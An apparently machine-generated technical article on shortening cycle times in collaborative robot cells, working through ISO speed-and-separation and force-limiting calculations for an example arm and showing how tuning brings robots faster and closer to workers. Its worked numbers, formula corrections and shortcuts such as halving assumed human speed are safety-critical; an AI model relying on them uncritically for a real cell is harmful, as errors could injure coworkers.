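# Cycle-time optimisation in collaborative industrial robots and encroachment on human coworkers

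## Shared robot cells, cycle time and the rules for motion near people

A shared robot cell is an industrial workstation in which a robot arm and a person work in the same space during production, usually with no fence between them. Cycle-time optimisation means shortening the time the cell needs for each part. The measures that protect the person mostly slow or stop the arm, so an engineer trying to save time will tend to weaken them by raising the arm's speed, letting it move closer to the person and shortening its pauses. But where every approach to the person triggers a slowdown, a robot that stays farther away may finish sooner.

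A typical cell has an arm on a bench or pedestal, a gripper, a fixture that holds the part, some trays of components, and a worker who fits or checks parts within the arm's reach. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the working group behind the current international standard, points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that such a cell needs safeguarding, which laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can provide without a guard or cage. Firms put people and robots in the same cell because people are good at imprecise tasks and robots at repetition. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, add that short set-up times make automation affordable for small batches, and cite operational studies in which working with a robot cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with all-human work. That best-case figure gives little indication of how a shared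 cell would compare with a fenced robot running at full speed.

### What a cycle is made of

Cycle time is the time from the start of one work cycle to the start of the next. It can refer to the robot alone or to the robot and worker together. The difference matters because, if the worker is the slower of the two, a faster arm only spends more time waiting. Throughput is the number of finished cycles or parts per unit of time. A station that makes a part every ten seconds produces 360 an hour. Cutting the cycle to nine seconds raises this to 400, for much the same wages, floor space and machinery. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) calls the steady reduction of process time a primary goal of industrial automation.

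The robot's share of the cycle consists mainly of travel between points, gripping and releasing, waiting (for a part, a machine or the worker), and safety slowdowns and stops. According to *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), engineers have traditionally estimated the robot's time from its speed, acceleration and travel distance, and the worker's from Method-Time Measurement, a system of standard times for basic hand and body movements. Neither method accounts for safety slowdowns, which depend on where a person is standing. These slowdowns lengthen the cycle and make it vary from one part to the next.

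The amount of production time a shared cell loses depends heavily on its safety rule. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recorded laser scans and robot movements while a cell built ten motors with workers present, then replayed the recordings under different safety strategies. The paper's own monitor added an estimated 9% to production time compared with no intervention, while a cruder stop-and-go rule added 23%. Ten motors is a small sample and the delays come from simulation, so neither percentage should be applied to another plant. The difference between the two rules is still informative because the work and the workers' movements were identical in both cases.

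Part of the lost cycle time comes from running the robot at one cautious speed. Bricher and Müller write that integrators usually estimate contact forces before installation, then limit the robot everywhere to the lowest speed that any point in the workspace allows, even when nobody is near. Their camera-based alternative shortened the cycle by up to 15% in a screwdriving test, though they present it as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. A working plant also has less freedom to make adjustments than a laboratory. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) notes that every layout of the protective field has to pass acceptance testing. A plant can therefore realistically choose only among a few approved layouts, and it makes sense to pick the one with the smallest expected loss of cycle time.

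### Three forms of encroachment

Encroachment, as used here, is robot motion that is faster near the coworker, closer to them, or more likely to touch them than it was before the tuning. These changes can occur separately. A programmer who raises the speed of a move past the worker's elbow makes the robot faster there without changing its path. Straightening a curved path may bring the gripper 20 cm closer at the same speed. Deleting a half-second pause in which the worker used to withdraw a hand makes contact more likely without changing the robot's speed or path.

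The order of tasks can have the same effect as the deleted pause. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) describes how robot and person get in each other's way and safety stops become more frequent when software schedules the work without considering safety. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) proposes choosing tasks so that the two avoid entering low-speed regions at the same time, in which case shortening the cycle also means keeping them farther apart.

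Encroachment differs from breaking a limit because it is measured against how the same cell ran earlier. A cell that began with generous margins can be tuned so that the robot moves faster and closer to the coworker while staying within every limit. The risk assessment has to determine whether that is acceptable, but the coworker may notice the change either way.

### The safety rules in outline

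Three kinds of safety rule govern motion near people.

Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), sensors track the gap between robot and person, and the robot slows and stops before the person can reach it. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that still allows the robot to stop in time, given its speed and the person's assumed speed.

Power and force limiting (PFL) allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays under a limit for the body part touched. The limits differ between free contact, where the body part can recoil, and clamped contact, where it is trapped against something.

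In hand guiding, the worker steers the arm directly while pressing a control, and the arm moves only under that guidance. It matters less for cycle time because the worker sets the pace.

SSM adds a great deal to cycle time, but only while a worker is near. PFL on its own keeps the robot slow all the time. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the technical manual of the US workplace safety regulator, notes that PFL robots usually run well below the speeds they are physically capable of. Many integrators therefore combine the two, so that the robot runs fast while nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact would be permissible when someone approaches.

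### From ISO 10218 to the 2025 edition

The main rules come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace them back to 2006, when ISO published ISO 10218-1 on the robot itself. In 2011 ISO revised that part and added ISO 10218-2 on building robots into working systems. The 2011 edition addressed collaborative robotics, but practitioners still lacked detail, especially numbers. ISO took its later definition of collaborative operation from that edition, and OSHA cites a clause in the 2011 Part 2 on setting the parameters of force-limited robots. Hartmann and colleagues' claim that the edition did not address collaborative robotics is therefore too strong.

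These arrived in 2016 with ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplemented the two standards. Its British printing, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), lists four methods: hand guiding, SSM, PFL and a safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stays powered but still while a person is in its space. According to a note in the introduction, the force and power values "are expected to evolve in future editions", but Zanella and colleagues report that ISO kept the contact limits unchanged when it revised ISO 10218 in 2025.

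The 2025 edition incorporated most of the 2016 specification, chiefly in Part 2, where annexes cover the separation distance, the contact limits and the validation of PFL applications. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition has three types of collaboration and no longer includes the monitored stop among them. The United States has adopted it as R15.06-2025, and the European Union listed it as a harmonised standard in September 2026.

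ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. The same arm poses a different hazard with a foam pad in its gripper than with a screwdriver bit. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) defines the robot application as a machine made up of the robot, its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the supporting equipment and the task program. Anyone who rewrites the program to shorten the cycle has therefore changed part of what the safety assessment covered, even if the hardware is unchanged.

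### Who sets what

The robot's maker follows Part 1 and supplies the arm, its controller and their built-in safety functions. According to Nelson Shea, the 2025 edition requires more than 20 such functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. The integrator, the firm or department that builds the robot into a working cell, follows Part 2. It designs the layout, chooses tools and sensors, sets the safety parameters and is responsible for the risk assessment. The employer runs the cell and has to keep it compliant. OSHA's manual, which is based on the earlier US edition, advises employers to re-check stopping performance, safety distances and safety settings periodically.

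These roles can overlap. Many firms buy a robot and assemble the cell themselves. Nelson Shea says Part 2 applies to these firms, even if they may not think so, because its requirements cover integration work no matter who does it. A production engineer in such a firm may both tune the cycle and be responsible for the risk assessment.

The cell also separates task software from safety-rated functions. The task program sets where the arm goes and how fast, and people edit it often. The safety-rated functions monitor the arm's actual motion and slow or stop it if it exceeds a limit, and they must meet stricter design and testing requirements. Engineers grade their reliability by performance level, from a to e, with e the most reliable. IBF Solutions gives level d as the default for the function that limits a robot to reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s.

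A low speed set in the task program therefore does not count as protection by itself, since the next edit could raise it. OSHA likewise says that where safety depends on speed, a safety function should monitor that speed. To detect changes to safety settings, the manual suggests comparing checksums, which are short codes that the software calculates from the settings and that change when a setting does. This check is quick but covers only the safety parameters. Moving a point on the path 10 cm towards the worker, or reordering two tasks, would not change the checksum.

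### Planners, learned policies and rewards

Two kinds of task software optimise cycle time. One kind, the planner, computes a path, its timing or the order of tasks from an explicit model and a stated objective, such as "reach the tray in the least time without hitting the fixture". An engineer can read the objective and check whether it includes the worker.

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations such as camera images and joint positions into robot commands. Engineers train it rather than programming its behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, one common training method, the policy tries many movements and software scores them with a reward, a number that training aims to increase. If the designers subtract a little from the reward for each passing moment, the policy learns to finish faster. Closeness to a person lowers the reward only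 if the designers also subtract something for it, or if it triggers slowdowns during training that add time.

Accounting for people does not by itself make either kind of software a safety function. Some designs add a safety layer, a separate program that checks each command and replaces unsafe ones. Research papers often call it a shield. Each override of the planner or policy, often by braking, is called an intervention.

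### The example cell

One imaginary cell carries the calculations from here on. An arm moves parts between two points while a worker assembles beside it.

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass | about 15 kg | The mass with which the arm acts at the point and in the direction of contact |
| Distance between the points | 1.2 m | Length of the direct path |
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | Highest programmed speed |
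| Reaction time | 0.15 s | From detecting a person to the start of braking |
| Braking | 2.5 m/s² | Rate at which the arm sheds speed |
| Uncertainty allowance | 0.25 m | Margin for position errors and for reach into the sensed area before detection |
| Assumed human speed | 1.6 m/s | Speed at which the worker might approach |

Two of these values are simplifications. The effective mass of 15 kg represents a range, because effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. The speed of 1.6 m/s is the customary assumption when no sensor measures the person's speed, but only for gaps above half a metre. Bricher and Müller use 2.0 m/s for smaller gaps.

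Suppose the arm also accelerates and brakes at 2.5 m/s². It then spends 0.6 s accelerating, 0.2 s at top speed and 0.6 s braking, so the direct move takes 1.4 s. Raising the top speed would save only about a hundredth of a second, because over 1.2 m the arm would have to start braking when it reached about 1.73 m/s.

Reducing the slowdowns could save much more time. Engineers express them as speed scaling, the fraction of its programmed speed at which the safety system lets the robot run. At a scaling of 0.5 throughout, the move takes 2.8 s, which is 1.4 s longer than at full speed. A detour that lengthens the path by 30 cm adds only about 0.2 s. If the detour avoids the slowdown entirely, it is quicker on average when the worker would otherwise have slowed more than one move in seven. When the worker is seldom near, the direct path is quicker on average, so tuning for cycle time alone would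 send the arm past them.

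## Calculating the separation distance and the speed it allows

Whether a detour saves time depends on where the slowdown begins, which can be found under SSM with a short calculation. When a sensor detects someone approaching, the arm keeps moving while the safety system reacts and then while the arm brakes, and the person may keep walking throughout. The protective separation distance has to cover how far the arm and the person can travel in that time, plus an allowance for reach and measurement error.

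### Building up the distance

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) gives the distance as a sum of six lengths. Three are the distances travelled by the person, by the robot while it reacts, and by the robot while it stops. The other three are the distance a hand can reach into the sensed area before detection, the error in the person's measured position, and the error in the robot's. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi, 2022) uses a single allowance, C, instead, as does the example cell.

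In general, the travel terms are integrals of speed over time. They simplify if the robot holds its speed until it brakes, then brakes at a constant rate, while the person approaches at a constant speed. Let v be the robot's speed towards the person and v_h the person's speed towards the robot, both positive when they close the gap. T_r is the reaction time and *a* is the braking rate.

- The robot needs v/a seconds to brake, so it comes to rest T_r + v/a seconds after detection. In that time the person covers v_h(T_r + v/a).
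- While reacting, the robot covers v·T_r.
- While braking, it averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/(2a).

Adding the allowance gives

S = v_h(T_r + v/a) + v·T_r + v²/(2a) + C

The Part 2 annex on this distance is normative (ISO, 2025), so an integrator has to follow it to claim conformity. The example cell takes its reaction time, braking rate, allowance and human speed from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), whose tests used a UR10e arm. Those values give the following terms.

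| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot reacting | Robot braking | Allowance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.23 m | 0.45 m | 0.25 m | 2.13 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the distance at each speed. Slowing the arm from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s shortens the person's walk by 0.64 m and the arm's travel by 0.55 m, so slightly more of the reduction comes from the shorter stopping time than from the arm's shorter path. For a stationary arm the formula still gives 0.49 m, made up of the 0.24 m the person could walk during the reaction time and the allowance.

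The simple formula gives too small a gap if the arm is speeding up when the person appears. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s and accelerating at 2.5 m/s² will reach 1.38 m/s before it starts to brake. It then needs a gap of 1.93 m, but the formula gives 1.48 m. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives a version for moving hazards with an extra term for acceleration during the response time. A simpler precaution is to set v to the highest speed the arm could reach before braking.

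### From the gap to the permitted speed

While the cell is running, the sensors supply the gap and the speed limit has to follow from it. Multiplying the formula by 2a and collecting the terms in v gives

v² + 2(v_h + a·T_r)v = 2a(S − C − v_h·T_r)

Adding (v_h + a·T_r)² to both sides completes the square, and the positive root is

v = √[(v_h + a·T_r)² + 2a(S − C − v_h·T_r)] − (v_h + a·T_r)

For the example cell this becomes v = √[3.90 + 5(S − 0.49)] − 1.975, with S in metres. The permitted speed is zero at 0.49 m, 0.56 m/s at 1 m and the full 1.5 m/s at 2.13 m.

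Faroni and colleagues publish the same result in expanded form. Parma and colleagues also give that expression but say v_h is negative, although elsewhere in the paper they count movement towards the robot as positive. A programmer who took this literally and entered −1.6 would get a limit 3.2 m/s too high at every gap, and the example arm would never slow down. Pupa and colleagues treat braking as a negative acceleration. Entering it as a positive number in their formula would allow 0.27 m/s at a gap of 1.48 m instead of the correct 1.0 m/s, which wastes time but isn't dangerous. Their formula also needs the stopping time as an input, and the stopping time depends on the speed, so the two have to match. To check quickly for the dangerous error in the sign of v_h, a programmer can enter the gap for a stationary arm, here 0.49 m, and confirm that the result is zero.

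### Fixed zones and continuous monitoring

In the usual fixed-zone arrangement, as Pupa and colleagues describe it, the robot runs at full speed while the person is in an outer green zone, slows when they enter a yellow zone and stops when they enter a red one. Nothing measures the person's speed. If the example cell used half speed in the yellow zone, the arm would have to stop for anyone within 1.20 m and could run at full speed only beyond 2.13 m. Continuous monitoring instead recalculates the permitted speed as the gap changes.

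| Gap | Continuous monitoring | Three fixed zones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s | stopped |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | stopped |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 1.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s |

The difference matters most when a worker spends much of the cycle about a metre from the arm. At that distance, fixed zones would keep the arm stopped, while continuous monitoring would let it run at more than a third of its top speed.

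Fixed zones can add more cycle time than the table suggests, because a zone that never moves may have to surround everywhere the arm can reach. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* replaced such a zone with spheres around the robot's links, which grew as the robot sped up and shrank as it slowed. The paper reports that production took 11% longer with the spheres than with no intervention. The software recalculated the spheres every 0.1 s. The reaction time should include an interval like that, because a person may step in just after a reading. In the example cell, an extra 0.1 s would add 0.31 m to the separation distance at top speed.

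Some arrangements fall in between. Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019), in *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, fitted rings of laser rangefinders to the links of a UR10 arm. The arm had only three settings: stopped, half speed and full speed. The distances at which it switched could be fixed, or could vary with either the arm's speed towards the person or the speed at which the two were closing on each other.

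Making a fixed zone smaller does not always save time. Fewer passers-by enter it and stop the robot, but the robot has to brake harder or run more slowly. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* replays people's recorded movements against each permitted layout and adds up the time lost to stops and to lower speed. For one production cell the method proposed a cut from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and output across the two test cells rose by 9% on average. The same cut in the example cell would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s. To keep the higher speed, the arm would have to brake at 3.5 m/s² instead of 2.5.

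Continuous monitoring needs safety-rated sensors that can locate a person, not just detect that someone has crossed a line. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assigns this job to external observer systems built into the cell. The measured separation distance can therefore be inaccurate even when the robot is accurate. According to Parma and colleagues, certified real-time tracking of people has started to reach the market since the publication of a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices.

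Fixed fields are easier to test and explain. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* increase the robot's speed linearly with distance between an inner stop field and an outer warning field, partly because a safety assessor can follow that rule. In the example cell, increasing the speed linearly from zero at 0.49 m to full speed at 2.13 m would keep it below the calculated limit throughout. At one metre, the robot could move at 0.47 m/s instead of 0.56 m/s, which is a small loss of speed for a simpler rule.

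### Trimming the braking, sensing and allowance terms

An engineer can save time by changing any term in the formula. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time in the example cell.

| Change | Gap needed at 1.5 m/s | Speed allowed at 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 m | 0.56 m/s |
| Braking at 3.5 m/s² instead of 2.5 | 1.72 m | 0.72 m/s |
| Reaction time of 0.10 s instead of 0.15 | 1.97 m | 0.67 m/s |
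| Allowance of 0.15 m instead of 0.25 | 2.03 m | 0.66 m/s |
| Human speed of 0.8 m/s instead of 1.6 | 1.53 m | 0.95 m/s |
| Arm crossing at right angles to the line to the person | 1.45 m | 0.80 m/s |

Halving the assumed human speed raises the permitted robot speed at one metre more than any other change here, and it needs no new equipment. If the worker stayed one metre away and the safety system scaled the whole 1.2 m move to the permitted speed, halving the assumption would cut the move time from 3.7 s to 2.2 s. Nobody could tell from the cycle times alone whether the saving came from a better machine or a smaller safety margin.

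Harder braking is a real improvement if the arm can achieve it with the load it carries. With the same braking force, a heavier payload takes longer to stop, and the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Braking distance also depends on the arm's posture and which joint is moving. Kumar and colleagues tested with a half-turn of the base because that joint has the largest braking distance at high speed. According to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, the drive train and the load that the fixture and workpiece can bear limit how hard robots with large payloads can brake. Part 1 of ISO (2025) has a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

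The margin shrinks when the calculation uses a braking rate measured with a light load but the robot carries a heavy one. If the example arm braked at 2.0 m/s² but the calculation used 2.5 m/s², the gap at top speed would be 0.35 m too small, which is more than the allowance. A stopping test with the heaviest part at full reach would reveal the error.

The reaction time includes the sensor's response, the safety controller's cycle and the engagement of the brakes. Because the person and the arm are both moving, each hundredth of a second adds about 3 cm to the required separation at top speed. A faster scanner or controller shortens the reaction time without reducing the safety margin, but replacing the worst measured value with an average does reduce it. Pilz says that engineers measuring the overall response time should use the highest of ten readings.

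A filter that smooths noisy distance readings also delays them, which is easy to overlook. Kumar and colleagues smoothed heavily while the person was moving away, lightly while the person approached, and not at all once the person was within the stopping distance. Most of the delay therefore occurs as the arm returns to speed, where it lengthens the cycle without reducing safety. If the assumed reaction time is too short, time-stamped logs will show the brakes engaging late, perhaps in only some of the trials.

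The allowance depends mainly on how well the cell senses people. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives a typical robot position error of 0.1 mm, which is small enough to ignore. Errors in locating the person come from low scanner resolution and imperfect alignment of the scans. The engineer also has to add the distance a hand can reach before it is detected. A finer sensor justifies a smaller allowance if it detects hands, but a system that tracks only the torso needs a larger one because an outstretched arm extends well beyond 0.25 m.

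The same allowance may also cover errors unrelated to the sensor. Parma and colleagues use theirs to cover changes in the person's acceleration that their prediction misses, so anyone who reduced it after fitting a better camera would lose that protection too. The allowance is too small if, in a test with a hand or dummy arm, the hand is already deeper inside the sensed area than the allowance permits when the system first responds.

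### The assumed human speed

The human speeds customarily used in the calculation come from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards. Pilz reports that the 2024 edition uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arm movements. If 2.0 m/s gives a distance over half a metre, the engineer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s but must keep a gap of at least half a metre. In the example cell, 2.0 m/s gives 0.55 m even when the robot arm is stationary, so 1.6 m/s applies throughout and the half-metre minimum only raises 0.49 m to 0.50 m. The higher speed matters more in cells with quick sensors and small allowances, where the distance can be under half a metre.

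People can move faster than either value. ISO (2024), in *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards*, calls the speeds proven in practice but leaves out running, jumping and falling. If someone ran at 3 m/s towards the example arm from the calculated distance of 1.48 m while the arm was moving at 1.0 m/s, it would still be moving at about 0.4 m/s on contact.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed a human speed of only 0.8 m/s, citing the size of the workspace, and allowed 8 cm for reach. It described the resulting distance as conservative. With steady braking, the paper's values give about 0.35 m. People in a small workspace may be unable to walk, but they can still reach quickly, and at 2.0 m/s the distance would be 0.63 m. The low value did little harm in that experiment, because the robot moved at no more than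 0.3 m/s and the calculation was meant to illustrate tuning, but in a production cell it would reduce the safety margin.

Measuring the person's actual speed is better founded, provided the sensors are reliable enough for a safety function. Pupa and colleagues argue that this improves performance without violating the safety constraints. They treat the measured speed as constant while the robot stops, reasoning that people change speed more slowly than robots do. This assumption is weakest when the person is standing still. If they were a metre away, the formula would allow the example arm to run at its full 1.5 m/s. In the worst case, the person would immediately step forward at 1.6 m/s, and the arm would still be moving at about 1 m/s on contact.

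Parma and colleagues add the person's measured acceleration to the prediction, which should reduce this problem. In their test with a real arm, however, a person sometimes approached so fast that the predicted gap fell below the minimum before the arm could reverse. They suggest a larger allowance, which would lose some of the time saved.

If the assumed human speed is too low, the error may go unnoticed for months because people at a workbench mostly move slowly. The most useful measurement to record is the gap between the person and the arm when the arm stops. If that gap is smaller than the allowance, either someone approached faster than assumed or another value in the formula is wrong.

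Planning software may use another value for human speed. Faroni and colleagues set it to zero when planning paths because they could not predict it with much confidence. This does not affect safety as long as the running robot's speed limit is based on the full value. But path planning for the example cell would then assume full speed at one metre, where the safety system would allow only 0.56 m/s.

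### Counting only motion towards the person

An arm that crosses in front of a worker approaches them more slowly than one moving straight towards them at the same speed. Pupa and colleagues therefore limit only the part of each link's velocity that points towards the person. This saves cycle time by using better information about positions and directions, but a shortcut in the calculation can greatly exaggerate the saving.

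An arm moving sideways travels less towards the person but takes just as long to stop. At 1.5 m/s the example arm needs 0.75 s to react and stop, and in that time the worker could walk 1.2 m into its path. Adding the allowance brings the required gap to 1.45 m. Entering a speed of zero towards the person in the short formula gives only 0.49 m, as if the arm were already stationary. The formula divides the speed towards the person by the full braking rate, but when an arm brakes along its path, only part of that braking acts in the person's direction. The engineer should calculate the stopping time from the arm's full speed and use the speed towards the person only to calculate how far the arm itself travels. On a curved path, this should be the highest speed towards the person that the arm could reach before it stops.

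Testing only from straight ahead would miss this error, because the component equals the full speed in that direction. A test from the side would reveal it if the tester reached the arm's path before the arm had stopped. The elbow needs the same check as the gripper, because the elbow can swing towards the worker while the gripper moves away.

Even the correct calculation permits some encroachment. At a gap of one metre, it allows the arm to cross in front of the worker at 0.80 m/s. Counting the arm's full speed would limit it to 0.56 m/s.

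## Calculating a safe contact speed for each body part

Because PFL permits contact, its speed calculation starts from the force that the struck body part can take, not from a stopping distance. To convert this to a speed, the engineer needs to know how heavy the robot arm is at the point of contact and how far the flesh yields. The safe speed also depends heavily on whether the body part can move away.

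### Where the force limits come from

The limits began with Germany's accident insurers, whose 2009 BG/BGIA recommendations on designing workplaces with collaborative robots gave force and pressure limits for 15 regions of the body. KAN (2010), the German commission for occupational safety in standards work, said the limits were meant to keep the strain of a collision tolerable and that further research still had to validate them.

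DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, commissioned much of that research from the University of Mainz. According to DGUV's project page, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the goal was to find the pain threshold at 29 points relevant to work safety. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. According to Zanella and colleagues, the Mainz team tested 100 healthy adults by pressing slowly on each point until it began to hurt. ISO's committee then used the results in drafting the 2016 specification.

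Slow pressing is more like a hand being caught between the gripper and a fixture than like a knock. The specification therefore doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, based on other studies in which people tolerated brief loads better than lasting ones. The limits for the skull, forehead and face stay the same however short the contact.

### From a force limit to a speed

The specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the effective masses of the arm, m_R, and the body part, m_H. The spring represents the flesh and has stiffness k. The arm approaches at speed v, and the body part is at rest.

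- The spring is shortest, and the force greatest, when both masses move at the same speed. Their total momentum has not changed, so that speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H).
- The kinetic energy was ½m_R·v² before contact and is now ½m_R²·v²/(m_R + m_H). The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
- The spring now holds this energy. A spring under force F holds F²/(2k).

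Setting the two energies equal gives

v = F/√(μk)

When F is the force limit, v is the highest permitted speed. This speed doesn't depend on what happens after the peak force, including whether the robot and the body part bounce apart.

Zanella and colleagues derive the same limit but misprint its last form, which multiplies by the spring's energy instead of the square root of twice that energy. Using the misprinted formula would set the speed limit for a free hand at half the correct value and the limit for the abdomen 10% too high. They also give F/√(k·m), where m is the lighter of the two masses, as an upper bound on the speed. It is a lower bound, because the reduced mass is always smaller than either mass.

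### Free hand, clamped hand and chest

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for each body region. The hand has a limit of 140 N for lasting contact, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The chest has the same force limit, but a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The force limit doubles to 280 N when the body part is free to recoil. A clamped body part cannot recoil, so its mass is effectively infinite and the reduced mass is the arm's 15 kg.

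| Contact | Force limit | Reduced mass | Permitted speed | Time for the 1.2 m move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s | 1.4 s |
| Clamped hand, released within 0.5 s | 280 N | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s | 4.7 s |
| Clamped hand, held longer | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s | 9.1 s |
| Free chest | 280 N | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s | 2.5 s |
| Clamped chest, held longer | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.23 m/s | 5.3 s |

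Clamping cuts the permitted speed for a hand to about a tenth of its value for a hand that is free to move. The lower force limit halves the speed, and the hand's inability to recoil reduces it by a further factor of five. The permitted speed for the chest falls less, because the chest is so heavy that it hardly recoils even when free.

Cycle time therefore depends heavily on where a hand could get caught. If this could happen only in the last 10 cm of the move, beside the fixture, the arm could cover the rest at the chest limit of 0.54 m/s, slow to 0.13 m/s at the end and finish in 3.0 s instead of 9.1 s. Some research software classifies each possible contact as free or clamped while the arm runs. Zanella and colleagues note that without any tracking of the worker, the speed everywhere has to be set for the most sensitive body region. That is usually the face, which has a limit of 65 N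 and would hold the example arm to 0.13 m/s even in free contact.

The table assumes that the worker keeps still. The v in the formula is the closing speed between the robot arm and the body part, so a hand reaching towards the robot at 1 m/s leaves only 0.35 m/s for the robot arm. If the hand moves at 2.0 m/s, the speed ISO 13855 assumes for arm movements, contact would exceed the limit even with the robot stationary. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that the person does not actively move into a painful contact, and note that most PFL methods do the same.

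An engineer can also get the clamped case badly wrong while apparently following the specification. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) show that ISO/TS 15066 defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently, sometimes by whether the body part can recoil and sometimes by how long the contact lasts. Many robots back away as soon as they detect a collision, so a hand might be caught against a table for only a tenth of a second. That contact counts as clamping under the first definition but as "transient" under the second. An engineer who chose the second and entered the usual 0.6 kg would run the example arm at 1.35 m/s. By the spring model, the trapped hand would take about 1,400 N, five times the limit for brief contact. Even with the lower limit of 140 N, entering 0.6 kg allows a speed of 0.67 m/s and a force of about 700 N.

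Having the robot back away after contact does little to reduce the initial impact force. In the spring model, the force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds, which is 4 ms for the free hand and 22 ms for the clamped one. Thumm and colleagues' reaction scheme, which used a force sensor at the tool, took up to 100 ms. A quick retreat shortens the squeeze that follows and so may justify using the 280 N limit, but the robot must still be slow enough at impact to keep the peak force below that limit.

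### How heavy the arm is

The specification estimates the arm's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts. For a UR10e with no payload, this gives 10.9 kg, so the example cell's 15 kg corresponds to a UR10e carrying a gripper and part that together weigh about 4 kg.

The rule gives the same number for every posture and direction of impact. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how impact force changed with the arm's distance and height, and turned to an older formula to explain it:

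1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of contact, M describes the inertia of the joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. When the joints can easily move that point in direction u, the effective mass is low. An arm stretched out straight can barely move along its own length, so its effective mass in that direction becomes very large, and half its weight is far too low an estimate.

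More often, critics object that the rule is too strict. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the resulting speed limit severely conservative because the rule often greatly overestimates the mass. For a Franka Emika arm, the rule gives a mass of 5.5 kg, while the posture-dependent formula gave 2.9 kg in the position that Kirschner and colleagues tested. Benzi and colleagues propose limiting the arm's energy directly.

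The 2022 tests by Kirschner and colleagues are a reason not to simply switch to the lower number. The researchers drove four robot arms into a measuring device that imitated a clamped hand, at one position near the middle of each arm's working area and at another 10 to 20 cm farther out. The table compares the measured forces with the force the spring formula predicts for each test speed. The limit for brief contact was 280 N.

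| Arm | Effective mass used | Speed | Predicted | Measured, central | Measured, outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 10.9 kg | 0.28 m/s | 253 N | 316 N | 230 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.8 kg | 0.36 m/s | 256 N | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5-700 | 11.4 kg | 0.28 m/s | 258 N | 427 N | 292 N |
| Franka Emika | 5.5 kg | 0.40 m/s | 258 N | 289 N | 228 N |
| Franka Emika, posture-dependent mass | 2.9 kg | 0.55 m/s | 257 N | 413 N | 347 N |

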